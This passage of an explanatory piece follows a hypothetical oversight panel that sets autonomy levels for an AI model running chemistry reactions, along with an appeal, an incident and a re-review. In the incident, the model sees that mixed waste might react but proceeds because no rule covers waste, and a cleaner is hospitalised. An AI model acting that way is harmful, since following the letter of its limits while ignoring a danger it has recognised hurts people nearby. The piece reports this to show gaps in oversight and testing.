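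Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The estimate of once in 150 years is about 33 times that limit. Even if the guess of one in ten is far off, the panel sees a non-trivial likelihood of more than 50 deaths within a year, so the model has crossed the threshold for this equipment.

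After 45 days, the panel refuses Level 4 by six votes to one. It unanimously allows Level 2, where the model works alone within limits it can't change. The company must switch to 1-kilogram cylinders, which would lower the worst concentration upstairs to about 175 parts per million. A chemist must also approve each new reaction in the afternoon before the model runs it at night. The panel chose this condition after considering a question from the health department's pathogen reviews, whether a safer method would serve the same purpose. It publishes its reasons, along with a dissent from the process chemist, who thought Level 4 would be acceptable with the smaller cylinders.

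The company appeals, arguing that it will lose half of its experiments if the chemist has to approve each reaction separately. Three people who weren't on the first panel hear the appeal. They let the chemist approve families of similar reactions and leave the other conditions in place.

Four months later, the model finishes two permitted reactions and pumps the leftovers from both into the same waste bottle. The mixture heats up and bursts the bottle, and a cleaner who breathes the vapour spends a night in hospital. The model has stayed within every limit, because the limits cover the reactors but not the waste. The technician on the panel had asked about waste at the first hearing, but the others had accepted the company's answer that somebody emptied the bottles every morning.

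The laboratory immediately drops to Level 1, where a person approves each action. The company tells the board within 24 hours. An investigation starts within 48 hours, the limit US process-safety rules set for incidents that could have led to a catastrophic release. Eleven other laboratories use the same model, so the board orders them to have a person approve every waste transfer until the board knows the cause.

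At the re-review, the developer asks to keep the model's logs secret for commercial reasons. The panel reads them in full and agrees that the public version can leave out details of the company's products. The logs show that the model noted that the leftovers might react but went ahead because no rule mentioned waste. The evaluators therefore have to test both whether the model can recognise a danger and what it tends to do when it sees one that the rules don't cover.

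The panel restores Level 2 after five weeks. The company now has to use separate waste bottles with temperature sensors wired to the shutdown circuit, and the model has to pass another 300 runs with water, this time including the waste. By then the developer has released a newer model, which the company would rather use. The approval names the old one, so the company has to file again.
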